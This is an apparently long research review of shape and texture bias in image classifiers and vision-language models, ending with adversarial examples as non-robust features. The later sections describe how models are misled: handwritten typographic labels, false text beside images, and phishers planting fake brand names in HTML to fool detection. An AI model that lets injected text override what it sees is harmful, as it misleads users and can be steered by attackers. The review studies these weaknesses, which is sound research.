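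Kim and colleagues also object to the restricted choice of answers. An ImageNet classifier normally chooses among 1,000 classes, but the test allows only 16 broad categories. If the network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", and rabbits aren't on the list, the test records "cat". When they allowed every ImageNet class, CNNs named the shape for 4% of the pictures and the texture for 21% on average. With the restricted list, these figures rose to 20% and 30%. A network with these rates would have a shape bias of 16% when every class is allowed and 40% with the restricted list. However, restricting the list makes the comparison with people fairer, because they also had only 16 options.

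As an alternative, Kim and colleagues made 6,000 pictures that each contain only a shape or only a texture. They score each picture as 1/rank, where rank is the right class's place among all the classes a network can choose, so first place counts as 1 and fourth place as 0.25. For each network, they average these into one score for shape and another for texture. These scores show how well a network can use each cue, but they come from ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten others with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. The scores don't directly show which cue a network uses for an object that has both, such as a cat.

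### Changing the bias through training

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the bias came from ImageNet. They tested a CNN that could use only patches 9 pixels wide, with no information about how the patches fit together. It had the right class among its top five choices for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. If small patches are enough to do this well, a network has little need to learn whole shapes during training.

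Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The patch network reached only 10.0% accuracy on this Stylized-ImageNet, even after training on it. A ResNet-50 trained on the same pictures reached 79.0%, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. They concluded that texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". They also found a similar bias in a ResNet trained on Open Images, another photo dataset.

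They hoped a stronger shape bias would also make networks more robust, and their title says that it does. The stylized network did better than the ordinary one on most of their distorted pictures, such as those with added noise. But on a standard benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption, it had an error score of 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. Training on ordinary and stylized pictures together reduced the error to 69.3. The improvement may therefore have come from the greater variety of training pictures rather than the shape bias itself.

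Hermann and colleagues showed that the texture bias could change without using any paintings. Standard training repeatedly crops each photograph at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of the picture. A small crop of a dog often contains fur but no outline. Using central crops instead raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%.

They then kept random crops but required each crop to cover at least 64% of the picture, and added colour distortion, blur and noise. With stronger distortions and longer training, the shape bias reached 62.2%. Shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% and texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%, so this network had become better at using shape. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

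Changing the architecture had much less effect. Hermann and colleagues measured a shape bias of 23.2% for a ResNet-50 and 20.2% for a version that replaced every convolution with local attention. This is evidence against convolution being the cause of texture bias, although attention in that model covered only a small neighbourhood, unlike attention in a ViT.

The networks also contained more information about shape than their answers suggested. A simple classifier using the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 could identify the shape in a conflict picture 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time. Shape was easier to recover than texture from AlexNet's convolutional layers. Some of the shape information disappeared in the final steps before the answer, so texture bias depends partly on how the network uses its features.

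### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the original pictures and procedure. First, the textures contain colours and pieces of shape. A boat with the texture of chairs contains recognisable bits of chair, so a network that answers "chair" may be using those.

Second, style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object. A CNN combines evidence from every position, so the texture gets more weight than the shape. A control experiment in the 2018 study supports this objection. When Geirhos and colleagues filled object silhouettes with textures and left the background white, the CNNs' texture bias became less pronounced.

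The third objection is that the icons in the human test showed simplified outlines of the objects, so people who were unsure may have looked for the icon that matched the outline in the picture. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own study but didn't repeat the conflict test with names, so we don't know how much the icons affected people's answers.

They also argue that the conflict test measures the wrong thing. A network may classify an image by its texture because the texture is more conspicuous, even if it could recognise the object well without it. To measure what a network depends on, they remove one cue from ordinary pictures and see how much accuracy falls.

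They tested people and networks on 800 ImageNet photographs in four altered versions:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a grid of 3 by 3 squares and shuffled the squares.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a grid of 6 by 6, so that each square was about 37 pixels wide.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges.
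- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. The table gives accuracy on altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNet are newer CNNs, and DeiT is a ViT with a different training procedure.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
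|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| DeiT | 94 | 73 | 93 | 97 |
| Swin | 92 | 71 | 91 | 94 |
| CLIP with a ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without much of the texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The same architecture kept 62% without local shape when trained with the 2021 recipe of Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, so the weakness isn't a fixed property of ResNets. The ViT was almost level with this retrained ResNet, which is evidence against attributing the improvement to attention. CLIP came closest to people overall. Burgert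 and colleagues suggest that learning from captions may explain this, but CLIP also had far more training images than the standard ResNet.

Modern training doesn't guarantee the improvement. EfficientNet was also trained extensively with modern methods, yet it kept only 24% of its accuracy without local shape. Some architectures may therefore benefit less from such training than others, but these networks differ in too many ways to tell from the table which part of the design is responsible.

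### How much the removal test shows

The contrast between 80% and 28% depends heavily on how much of each cue the alterations removed. Burgert and colleagues measured this with two scores for texture, based on fine detail and local contrast, and two for shape, based on edges. At nearly the same filter settings, the filtered pictures kept about 52% of the original texture score, while the shuffled pictures kept about 18% of the shape score. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the test seems to compare a mild loss of texture with a severe loss of shape. A stronger filter would probably lower the 80%.

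The number of classes matters too, because telling two breeds of dog apart requires more surface detail than telling a dog from a truck. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after the texture filter and 24% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes, though corn, zebras and stone walls were among those that depended unusually little on local shape.

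Comparing people and networks on the same altered pictures avoids part of the problem. With texture reduced, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20%. By this measure, the old network depended on texture far more than people do, which is consistent with the 2018 study. It also depended more on local shape, losing 72% of its accuracy compared with 24% for people. Some of both losses may come from the altered pictures looking unfamiliar.

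Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by copying them from a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the edges alone and 7% with the squares shuffled, so the edges account for a good part of the loss but not all of it. The retrained ResNet scored about the same with the edges alone (55%) but much higher with shuffling (34%), so its advantage doesn't come from being less affected by the edges. It may come partly from training with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and so breaks up outlines in a similar way.

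The scoring rule was also strict, because a network got credit only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%. When Burgert and colleagues instead counted the top choice at any confidence, the standard ResNet-50's score without local shape rose from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's rose from 65% to 75%, close to the human score. The ranking of these networks stayed the same. The choice of photographs could also matter, because most were ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently.

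### Medical and satellite images

Unlike style transfer, the removal test does not need objects with recognisable outlines, so it can be used on images such as satellite pictures of farmland, which have no shape to combine with another texture. The study began as an attempt to compare models for everyday photographs with models for satellite images, according to *Rethinking how models "see"*, an announcement by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study.

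Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five medical and five satellite datasets. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on a task where guessing gives 50%, the model has kept half of its advantage.

Removing colour badly hurt performance on most of the medical datasets, which included skin lesions, blood cells and tissue samples. It made no difference for chest X-rays, which are already grey. The satellite models were the most sensitive to the loss of texture, and removing colour hurt them as well. Shuffling the squares did less harm with medical and satellite images than with everyday photographs.

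These models all had the same architecture, so neither "CNNs rely on texture" nor "CNNs rely on shape" holds as a general rule. Relying on texture may also be appropriate for satellite images, since surface pattern is much of what distinguishes a field from a residential area. Pretraining on ImageNet made the satellite models up to 20% less sensitive to the loss of texture or colour, which is further evidence that training affects these results.

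### Squares, circles and small networks

Kayyam (2026) rejects this conclusion in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, the slides for a position paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Kayyam argues that texture bias comes from convolution and that more data or augmentation won't remove it. The filters respond to small regions of an image, and pooling discards the exact positions that define a whole shape. On this account, augmentation changes a network's answers but not the mechanism behind the bias, so the bias can return when the images change.

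Kayyam tested this with pictures only 28 pixels wide. Every training picture contained either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and position. A network could therefore learn the task from shape, texture or both. Kayyam trained four types of network on 5,000 such pictures, without augmentation, and averaged ten runs of each:

- an ordinary CNN;
- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which connects every pixel to every unit and has no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels;
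- a ViT;
- a sparse CNN, which limits how many units can be active.

All four networks did almost perfectly when shape and texture agreed. When Kayyam swapped the textures, so that squares had dots and circles had stripes, accuracy at naming the shape collapsed because the networks mostly followed the texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The sparse CNN used shape more than the others, but this advantage disappeared on textured versions of MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Kayyam got the same result from removing cues as from putting them in conflict, and therefore sees no contradiction between the two methods.

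The advantage of small, artificial pictures is that the experimenter knows shape and texture both predict the label perfectly, which nobody can guarantee for photographs. The experiment shows that a network can learn to rely on texture even when shape would work just as well, and that this doesn't require any peculiarity of ImageNet.

It is much weaker evidence about the cause of the texture bias. The MLP has no convolution, pooling or local filters, yet it also did better with texture. Kayyam describes the MLP as a case in which reliance on texture "must emerge from data alone". If the data can produce the bias in an MLP, they may produce it in a CNN too.

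The two cues were probably not equally easy to learn, either. A circle that just fits inside a square covers 79% of it, so the two shapes differ only near the corners, which may be a few dozen pixels at this resolution. Stripes and dots differ throughout the object. Hermann and colleagues made the cues more comparable by using large letters composed of small letters, such as an H made of many S's. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small ones, and both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately. Only one cue predicted the answer in that experiment, so it shows what CNNs can learn but not which cue they rely on when both predict the answer, as Kayyam's does.

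Results from tiny networks are also hard to extend to large ones. Five thousand pictures are very few for a ViT, so its result here is weak evidence about a ViT trained on hundreds of millions. And because Kayyam used no augmentation, the experiment can't show whether augmentation would have removed the bias. In the larger experiments, augmentation changed the answers a great deal even with the same architecture. Kayyam may still be right that the mechanism survives, but showing this would require testing a retrained network on new kinds of pictures and finding that the bias returns.

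### Preference and dependence

The conflict test measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, while the removal test measures how accurate it remains when one of them is damaged. The two tests can give very different results for the same network. Suppose a network gives a class 3 points if its texture is present and 2 points if its shape is, then picks the class with the most points. An ordinary cat image gives "cat" 5 points. If a filter removes the fur, "cat" still gets 2 points, and if shuffling destroys the outline, it gets 3. No other class gets any points in either case, so the network answers correctly both times, and the removal test would show no dependence on either cue. But a cat with elephant skin gives "elephant" 3 points and "cat" 2, so the network follows the texture every time and has a shape bias of 0%.

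A network could also need both the fur and the outline to recognise a cat, in which case removing either would make it fail. On a conflict picture, it would probably choose neither the shape's category nor the texture's, and the shape-bias formula would exclude its answer.

The two sides also define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a pattern as texture if its statistics stay the same across a region, so a crowd of bottles is a texture even though each bottle has an outline. Burgert and colleagues count the outline of a part as local shape, which shuffling small squares of the image destroys. A network that detects bottle necks could therefore be classed as texture-biased in the first study and as dependent on local shape in the second. Burgert and colleagues suggest that this happened in 2018. The abstract of Kayyam's position paper, *Evidence and Implications of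 Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, likewise attributes most evidence of shape bias to local fragments.

The three accounts are closer on how the older networks behave than their titles suggest. All are compatible with a standard ResNet-50 that relies on small pieces of a picture and makes little use of the whole outline. The 3 by 3 shuffle fits this description, since the network kept 83% of its accuracy, but people kept 97%, so the shuffle is a weak test of global shape. The accounts disagree mainly about the cause. The evidence favours training over convolution, because the same ResNet-50 can have a shape bias of about 20% or 81%, and can keep 28% or 62% of its accuracy without local shape, depending on how it is trained.

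The 2018 experiment measured which cue models prefer when texture and shape conflict. That preference doesn't establish what they rely on in ordinary use, though the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues cites the experiment as evidence of this. The removal test gives more direct evidence, and it supports the claim that the standard ResNet-50 relies on texture, since the model lost about ten times as much accuracy as people did when texture was reduced. CLIP lost 5%, compared with 2% for people.

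## What transformers and vision-language models rely on in a picture

The highest scores on the cue-conflict test have risen since 2018, when the original ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22%. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) report 87% for their largest ViT, ViT-22B. People have a shape bias of 96%.

Attention, model size and training data could each contribute to the difference. ViT-22B uses attention, but it also has more than 800 times as many parameters as a ResNet-50 and was trained on about 4 billion pictures instead of 1.28 million. Comparisons of many models give some idea of how much each factor matters. They also show that a model with a high shape bias may still be poor at recognising whole shapes.

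### Architecture, data and training

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa et al., 2021) compared 52 models that differed in architecture, amount of data and training objective. The ViTs had a higher shape bias than most ordinary CNNs. But a ResNet-50 could also reach a higher shape bias than nearly all the other models after strong adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered to make it fail. The stronger this training, the more often the network chose the shape. It also handled random distortions such as noise worse, and turning the pictures by 90 degrees cut its accuracy by 50%.

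*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) measured the shape bias of 624 ImageNet classifiers, including CNNs and ViTs. Noisy Student, a CNN trained on 300 million pictures, had the highest shape bias, at just over 60%, and was also the most accurate model. More accurate models tended to have a higher shape bias, but the correlation was only 0.45, and within the ViT family it was not significant.

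CLIP gives a closer comparison, because OpenAI trained versions with different image encoders on the same captioned pictures. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of 59.8% for CLIP with a large ViT and 20.8% for CLIP with a ResNet-50. This suggests that architecture matters, although the ViT was also much larger. But *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found a significant shape bias in CLIP models with CNN encoders too. It also found that size alone can't explain the scores, since the larger of two CLIP ViTs trained on the same 80 million pictures scored 54% and the smaller scored 63%.

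The clearest evidence of how training affects shape bias comes from changing the training of a single network. When researchers fine-tuned the large CLIP ViT to predict ImageNet labels, its shape bias fell from 59.8% to 32.1%. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* reports a similar drop, but also reports that fine-tuning on ImageNet with CLIP's own objective preserved the shape bias. So texture bias depends on the training task as well as the pictures, whereas the 2018 study had attributed it to the ImageNet pictures alone. Predicting ImageNet labels doesn't always lead to a low shape bias, since ViT-22B still reached 87% after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

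| Model | Type | Training pictures | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | CNN | 400 million with captions | 21% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 1.28 million with labels | 22% |
| CLIP with a large ViT, fine-tuned | ViT | 400 million with captions, then ImageNet labels | 32% |
| CLIP with a large ViT | ViT | 400 million with captions | 60% |
| Noisy Student | CNN | 300 million, mostly without labels | just over 60% |
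| ViT-22B | ViT | about 4 billion, then ImageNet labels | 87% |

A higher shape bias doesn't make a model human-like in other ways. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli and colleagues (2021) found that an early ViT had a higher shape bias than CNNs, and that the categories it misclassified were closer to the ones people misclassify. But its errors were less human-like than a ResNet's when the comparison also included which wrong answers it gave.

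### The same pieces in a different order

A network can choose the shape in a conflict picture without recognising the whole shape. If a cat with elephant skin still has a cat's ears, a detector for pointed ears may be enough. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) ruled this out by using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches. In one pair, the patches form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

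They made the pairs with an image generator, which starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step. At every step, the generator estimated the noise ε twice, once for the current picture z as a wolf and once for the rearranged picture Πz as an elephant. It then undid the rearrangement in the second estimate and added the two:

ε = ε_wolf(z) + Π⁻¹ ε_elephant(Πz)

Removing this combined noise moves the same set of patches towards both animals at once.

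A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both objects correctly, choosing from nine categories, so guessing would succeed about 1.2% of the time. A model that detects which patches are present but ignores their order gives the same answer to both pictures, so it always fails. A model that names half of the objects correctly, with independent errors, would get only about a quarter of the pairs.

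Of the 86 models Doshi and colleagues tested, the best were ViTs trained without labels, such as DINOv2, or with text, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, and the highest scores approached those of people. A ResNet-50 got 17% of the pairs right. A ViT-B/16 trained on labels got 24%, while a SigLIP model with the same basic architecture got 78%, although their ImageNet accuracies were 76% and 75%. Attention alone is therefore not enough for a high score. SigLIP had a different objective and far more training data, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

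Training on stylized pictures, adversarial training and keeping only the most active units also raised shape bias considerably, but they had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across all the models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. They differ partly because shape bias also rises when a network gets worse at using texture without getting better at using shape.

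A model might solve the anagrams by looking at the seams where patches meet. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets, CNNs that can use only small areas of a picture, at most 33 pixels wide. The best BagNet reached 61% accuracy on ImageNet but got only 5.5% of the pairs right.

DINOv2's anagram score fell sharply when each patch in a single layer could attend only to patches one or two steps away, especially in the middle layers. Blocking only these nearby patches made little difference. The label-trained ViT depended less on distant patches, even though its architecture allowed it to use them.

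Architecture still matters, even among transformers. Versions of ViT-B/16 that encode the positions of patches relative to one another scored 39% to 53%, while the standard version scored 24%. These versions may also have differed in training, but the result suggests that knowing a model is a transformer isn't enough to explain what it can do with shape.

### How models represent texture

Texture has also become part of the comparison between CNNs and ViTs. de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, took 5,640 pictures of textures and made three synthetic versions of each, from fairly realistic to simple patterns of black and white squares. They then asked whether a model represents the versions in a similar way. For each picture i, they found its nearest neighbour j in one version, A, and looked up how close the corresponding pictures were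 in another version, B. If r_ij is the rank of j among the neighbours of i, their measure is

Δ = (2/N²) Σ r_ij^B, summed over the pairs with r_ij^A = 1

where N is the number of pictures. Δ is close to 0 if the nearest neighbours are the same in both versions and about 1 if they are unrelated.

Δ between the original textures and the two more realistic versions was at most about 0.1 for the three ViTs (CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT, which was trained to predict pixels) and about 0.9 for VGG-19, the only CNN. In a separate experiment, 51 people saw three textures for a fifth of a second and picked the odd one out. They often confused the same three kinds of texture that the ViTs represented similarly. Their accuracy correlated strongly with the scores of all three ViTs but not significantly with those of VGG-19.

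de Paolis and colleagues suggest that the architecture explains the difference. Their evidence for this is weak, because they tested one CNN and the correlation with people used only six pairs of texture types. They also say that all four models learned from ImageNet, but CLIP learned from captioned pictures from the internet.

The paper averages each ViT's vectors over all positions, which discards where in the picture a pattern lies, but describes no such step for VGG-19. The most realistic synthetic textures match the originals in the correlations between VGG-19's feature maps, but their details appear in different places. A comparison that keeps positions could therefore make VGG-19's representations of the original and synthetic textures look unrelated, even though the network registers the same texture.

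### What a prompt can change

A VLM might inherit the shape bias of its image encoder. Gavrikov and colleagues had a range of VLMs label the original conflict pictures by choosing from 16 lettered answers. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Among models that could also do the task by describing the picture freely, shape bias averaged 61.6% with lettered answers and 63.9% with descriptions.

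The paper also compares 11 VLMs with their image encoders. The VLMs' shape bias ranged from 9.5 percentage points below their encoder's to 7.4 points above it. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. These figures suggest that most VLMs inherit their encoder's overall bias nearly unchanged, although the paper emphasises that VLMs favour shape more than their encoders do. The VLMs and their encoders often made errors on different pictures, so individual answers changed more than the overall bias did.

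The prompt also affected shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues explicitly asked for the shape or the texture, and used another language model to search for more effective wording. For one VLM, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in accuracy. They searched for prompts on the same pictures used for the final test, so these prompts may work less well on new pictures.

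A VLM's shape bias depends on the question it is given as well as on the model. An ImageNet classifier such as a ResNet receives only a picture, so changing its bias on a given set of pictures requires changing the network. A low score for a VLM doesn't show that the model lacks information about shape, because a different question may lead it to use that information. Reporting the range of scores that prompts can produce would be more informative than reporting a single score. The effect of prompts also matters for safety, because a developer can correct an unwanted bias with an instruction, but a user may be able to undo the correction the same way.

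Prompts steer VLMs toward some features much more reliably than toward others. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, made pictures with seven other kinds of conflict, such as different objects on the left and right, or one object partly covering another. With a suitable prompt, four VLMs chose the object on the requested side at least 99.8% of the time. When the prompt asked for the partly covered object, they chose it only 54 to 68% of the time.

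One explanation is that the necessary information never reaches the language model in a usable form. Simple classifiers trained on the VLMs' internal activity identified the objects on the left and right with 96 to 99% accuracy, but reached at most 86% when one object covered another. Even 86% should allow better answers than the VLMs gave when prompted. Gavrikov and colleagues also added 32 learned vectors to the image encoder of two VLMs, leaving the other weights unchanged. Both models then chose the covered object about 97% of the time, so the pictures contained enough information.

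### Slant judged from texture

Slant judgments show how much visual information can be missing from an answer. Dots on a slanted surface look smaller and flatter the further away they are, and people can judge the slant from this alone, although they underestimate it. In earlier work, CNNs trained only to reconstruct such pictures reproduced several human biases, while CNNs trained on the correct slants did not.

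Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, showed VLMs pictures of two dotted surfaces meeting in a fold and asked for the angle. Most answers fell on a few round numbers. On 400 pictures with 200 different angles, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered 0° for 274, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered −45° for 301. None of the 12 recent models compared, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, gave answers that explained more than 16% of the variation in slant. The models were also no better than chance at telling whether the fold pointed towards the viewer or away. The human-like biases of the older CNNs can't appear in these answers, because the answers hardly depend on the angle.

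The image encoders did capture slant. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear regression predicting slant from the vectors that three smaller VLMs pass to their language models, and it explained 83 to 89% of the variation. They conclude that the language model fails to express the information the encoder provides.

Fine-tuning on labelled examples reduced the average error of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 48.3° to 4.7°, well below the 14.5° of the regression on its visual vectors. The answers still clustered around certain values, but those values were much closer together. So the language model could learn to use the information in the visual vectors, and its initial failure probably reflects its earlier training rather than a fixed limit.

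### Watermarks and backgrounds

Besides an object's own shape and texture, a model can rely on something that merely tends to appear with the object. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues described a classifier that recognised horses partly by a line of text that named the photograph's source and appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset. When they added the text to a picture of a car, the classifier called it a horse. This classifier used an older method than a CNN.

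Models trained with newer methods still rely on such shortcuts. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and Li and colleagues found in 2023 that adding a similar watermark affected nearly every modern vision model. In 2025, Kauffmann and colleagues found that Clever Hans effects are widespread in models trained without class labels, including CLIP-type models. This is unsurprising, because a watermark can help a model match a picture to its caption just as it can help predict a label.

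Models differ in how much they rely on backgrounds. Doshi and colleagues used a benchmark that measures how much a model relies on the main object rather than the scene behind it. Models that did well on the anagrams also tended to rely more on the object, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with only 0.32 for shape bias. A developer would therefore learn little about a model's reliance on backgrounds from its shape bias, and would do better to test it directly.

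### Words inside the picture

CLIP can read text in a picture, which gave it a new shortcut. In 2021 Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack, and it can be done with pen and paper by someone who knows nothing about the model's weights.

Writing in a picture still misleads small VLMs, but it misleads larger ones less. In one of the seven conflicts they tested, Gavrikov and colleagues wrote the name of one object over a picture of another and asked which option best described the image. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, chose the pictured object 29.4% of the time, while the version with 27 billion chose it 96.5% of the time. For InternVL3.5, the share rose from 39.5% at 1 billion parameters to 95.2% at 38 billion. People chose the pictured object 67.5% of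 the time, so the writing influenced the largest models less than it influenced people.

The larger models can still read the words, and a prompt can bring back the old behaviour. Gemma-4-12B chose the written word 6.6% of the time with a neutral question and 98.7% when the prompt asked for it. Examples were much less effective. After five in which the written word was the right answer, the models could often state the rule but followed it on only 3 to 35% of new pictures.

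### Words beside the picture

VLMs also receive text outside the picture, such as a description, a document or the user's question. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked ten VLMs questions about pictures and added a false description written by GPT-4o, with a warning that the text might contain errors. The table gives accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs. The last column covers cases where the model gave one answer from the picture alone and a different one from the text alone. It shows the share of final answers that matched the text answer, out of those that matched either one.

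| Model | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with false text | Answers following the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 67% | 68% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 71% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86% | 51% | 29% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83% | 43% | 68% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 29% | 86% |

The last column, like shape bias, leaves out answers that match neither source. By this measure, GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text about equally often, but GPT-4o lost 8 points of accuracy and Qwen2-VL-7B lost 35. False text can evidently lead a model to a wrong answer other than the one in the text.

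Telling the models to focus on the picture helped only slightly. When Qwen2-VL-7B was told to focus on the picture, 14.2% of its answers followed the text, compared with 16.8% when it was told to focus on the text. Fine-tuning on examples with different kinds of text worked better.

Deng and colleagues also tested a task closer to real use, identifying a website's brand from a screenshot and the site's HTML code. Phishers can insert a false brand name into the code to avoid detection. The false name reduced the accuracy of one open model, Molmo-7B-D, from 87% to 41%, but did not reduce the accuracy of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet.

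Newer models still have some of this weakness. *V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLMs, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on pictures that contradict common expectations, such as an object in an unusual colour. The models answered two prompts about each unusual feature, one neutral and one that asserted the usual but false answer.

In multiple-choice questions, the misleading prompt lowered accuracy by 12 points for Seed 1.6 and 14 for Gemma 3, but by less than one point for GPT-5.1. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better with it. Half of the models improved or lost no more than two points, which hardly supports the paper's claim that most suffered "significant performance degradation". Nearly all the reported percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 302, which suggests a sample of that size, small enough that differences of two or three points could be chance.

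The models were more vulnerable when they had to answer in their own words. The misleading prompt then lowered the accuracy of all 12 by 3 to 13 points. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash lost 3 points each, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which had improved slightly in the multiple-choice version, lost 10. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss a model's tendency to accept false text, even when the pictures and misleading claims are the same.

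## Adversarial examples as features of the data

A false description beside a picture, or a written label stuck on an apple, misleads a model in a way that anyone can notice. An adversarial example is harder to spot. It is an input with a change so small that a person would still classify it correctly, while a model gets it wrong. If C(x) is the class that a classifier gives to picture x, then x + δ is an adversarial example when

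C(x + δ) ≠ C(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the pixel values and ε is the largest change allowed.

Researchers have known since about 2013 that image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and many treated this as a malfunction caused by overfitting or by the huge number of possible pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial changes to an image often exploit patterns that really do predict the label, although people can't see them. On this view, a network can be vulnerable because it has learned its training data well.

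### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over the data. A feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives the most damaging change allowed to each picture:

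E[inf_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

The term inf_δ means that δ is the change that lowers y · f the most. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but such changes remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

Suppose that cat pictures are slightly lighter than dog pictures. Each picture has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. Each value is on average 0.01 above the overall mean in cat pictures and 0.01 below it in dog pictures, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.2. A single value is a poor guide to the class, but the average of all 3,072 gives the right class about 99.7% of the time. The usefulness of this average as a feature, measured by its correlation with the class, is 0.94. If someone shifts every value by 0.02 towards the other class, which a person would hardly notice, the correlation becomes −0.94. The shape of the ears might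 predict the class less well, but the same shift would barely affect it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't steer the network towards using the ears instead.

### Two altered datasets

To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes. They first tried to remove the non-robust features, using a network made robust by adversarial training. For each training picture, they adjusted another picture, chosen at random, until the network's last internal layer responded the same way to both. They gave the new picture the original's label. The features the robust network relied on therefore still predicted the label, while everything else came from an unrelated picture.

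They then trained a new network on this robust dataset in the ordinary way. As a control, they built a second dataset from an ordinary network by the same procedure. The table gives accuracy on the normal test pictures. The larger changes alter each pixel value by about 1% of the brightness range on average, and the smaller ones by half as much.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Smaller changes | Larger changes |
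|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original dataset | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original dataset | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data made an ordinarily trained network much more robust, though still far less so than adversarial training did.

The better-known experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough on their own. Ilyas and colleagues gave every training picture a wrong label, then changed the picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier predicted that label. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled. The wrong labels were picked at random in one version, while in the other every class was moved to the next one on the list, so cats were labelled "deer" and birds were labelled "cat".

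New networks trained on these pictures still did well on normal, correctly labelled ones. Accuracy was 63.3% with random labels and 43.7% with shifted labels, compared with 10% for guessing. On a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs and fish, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

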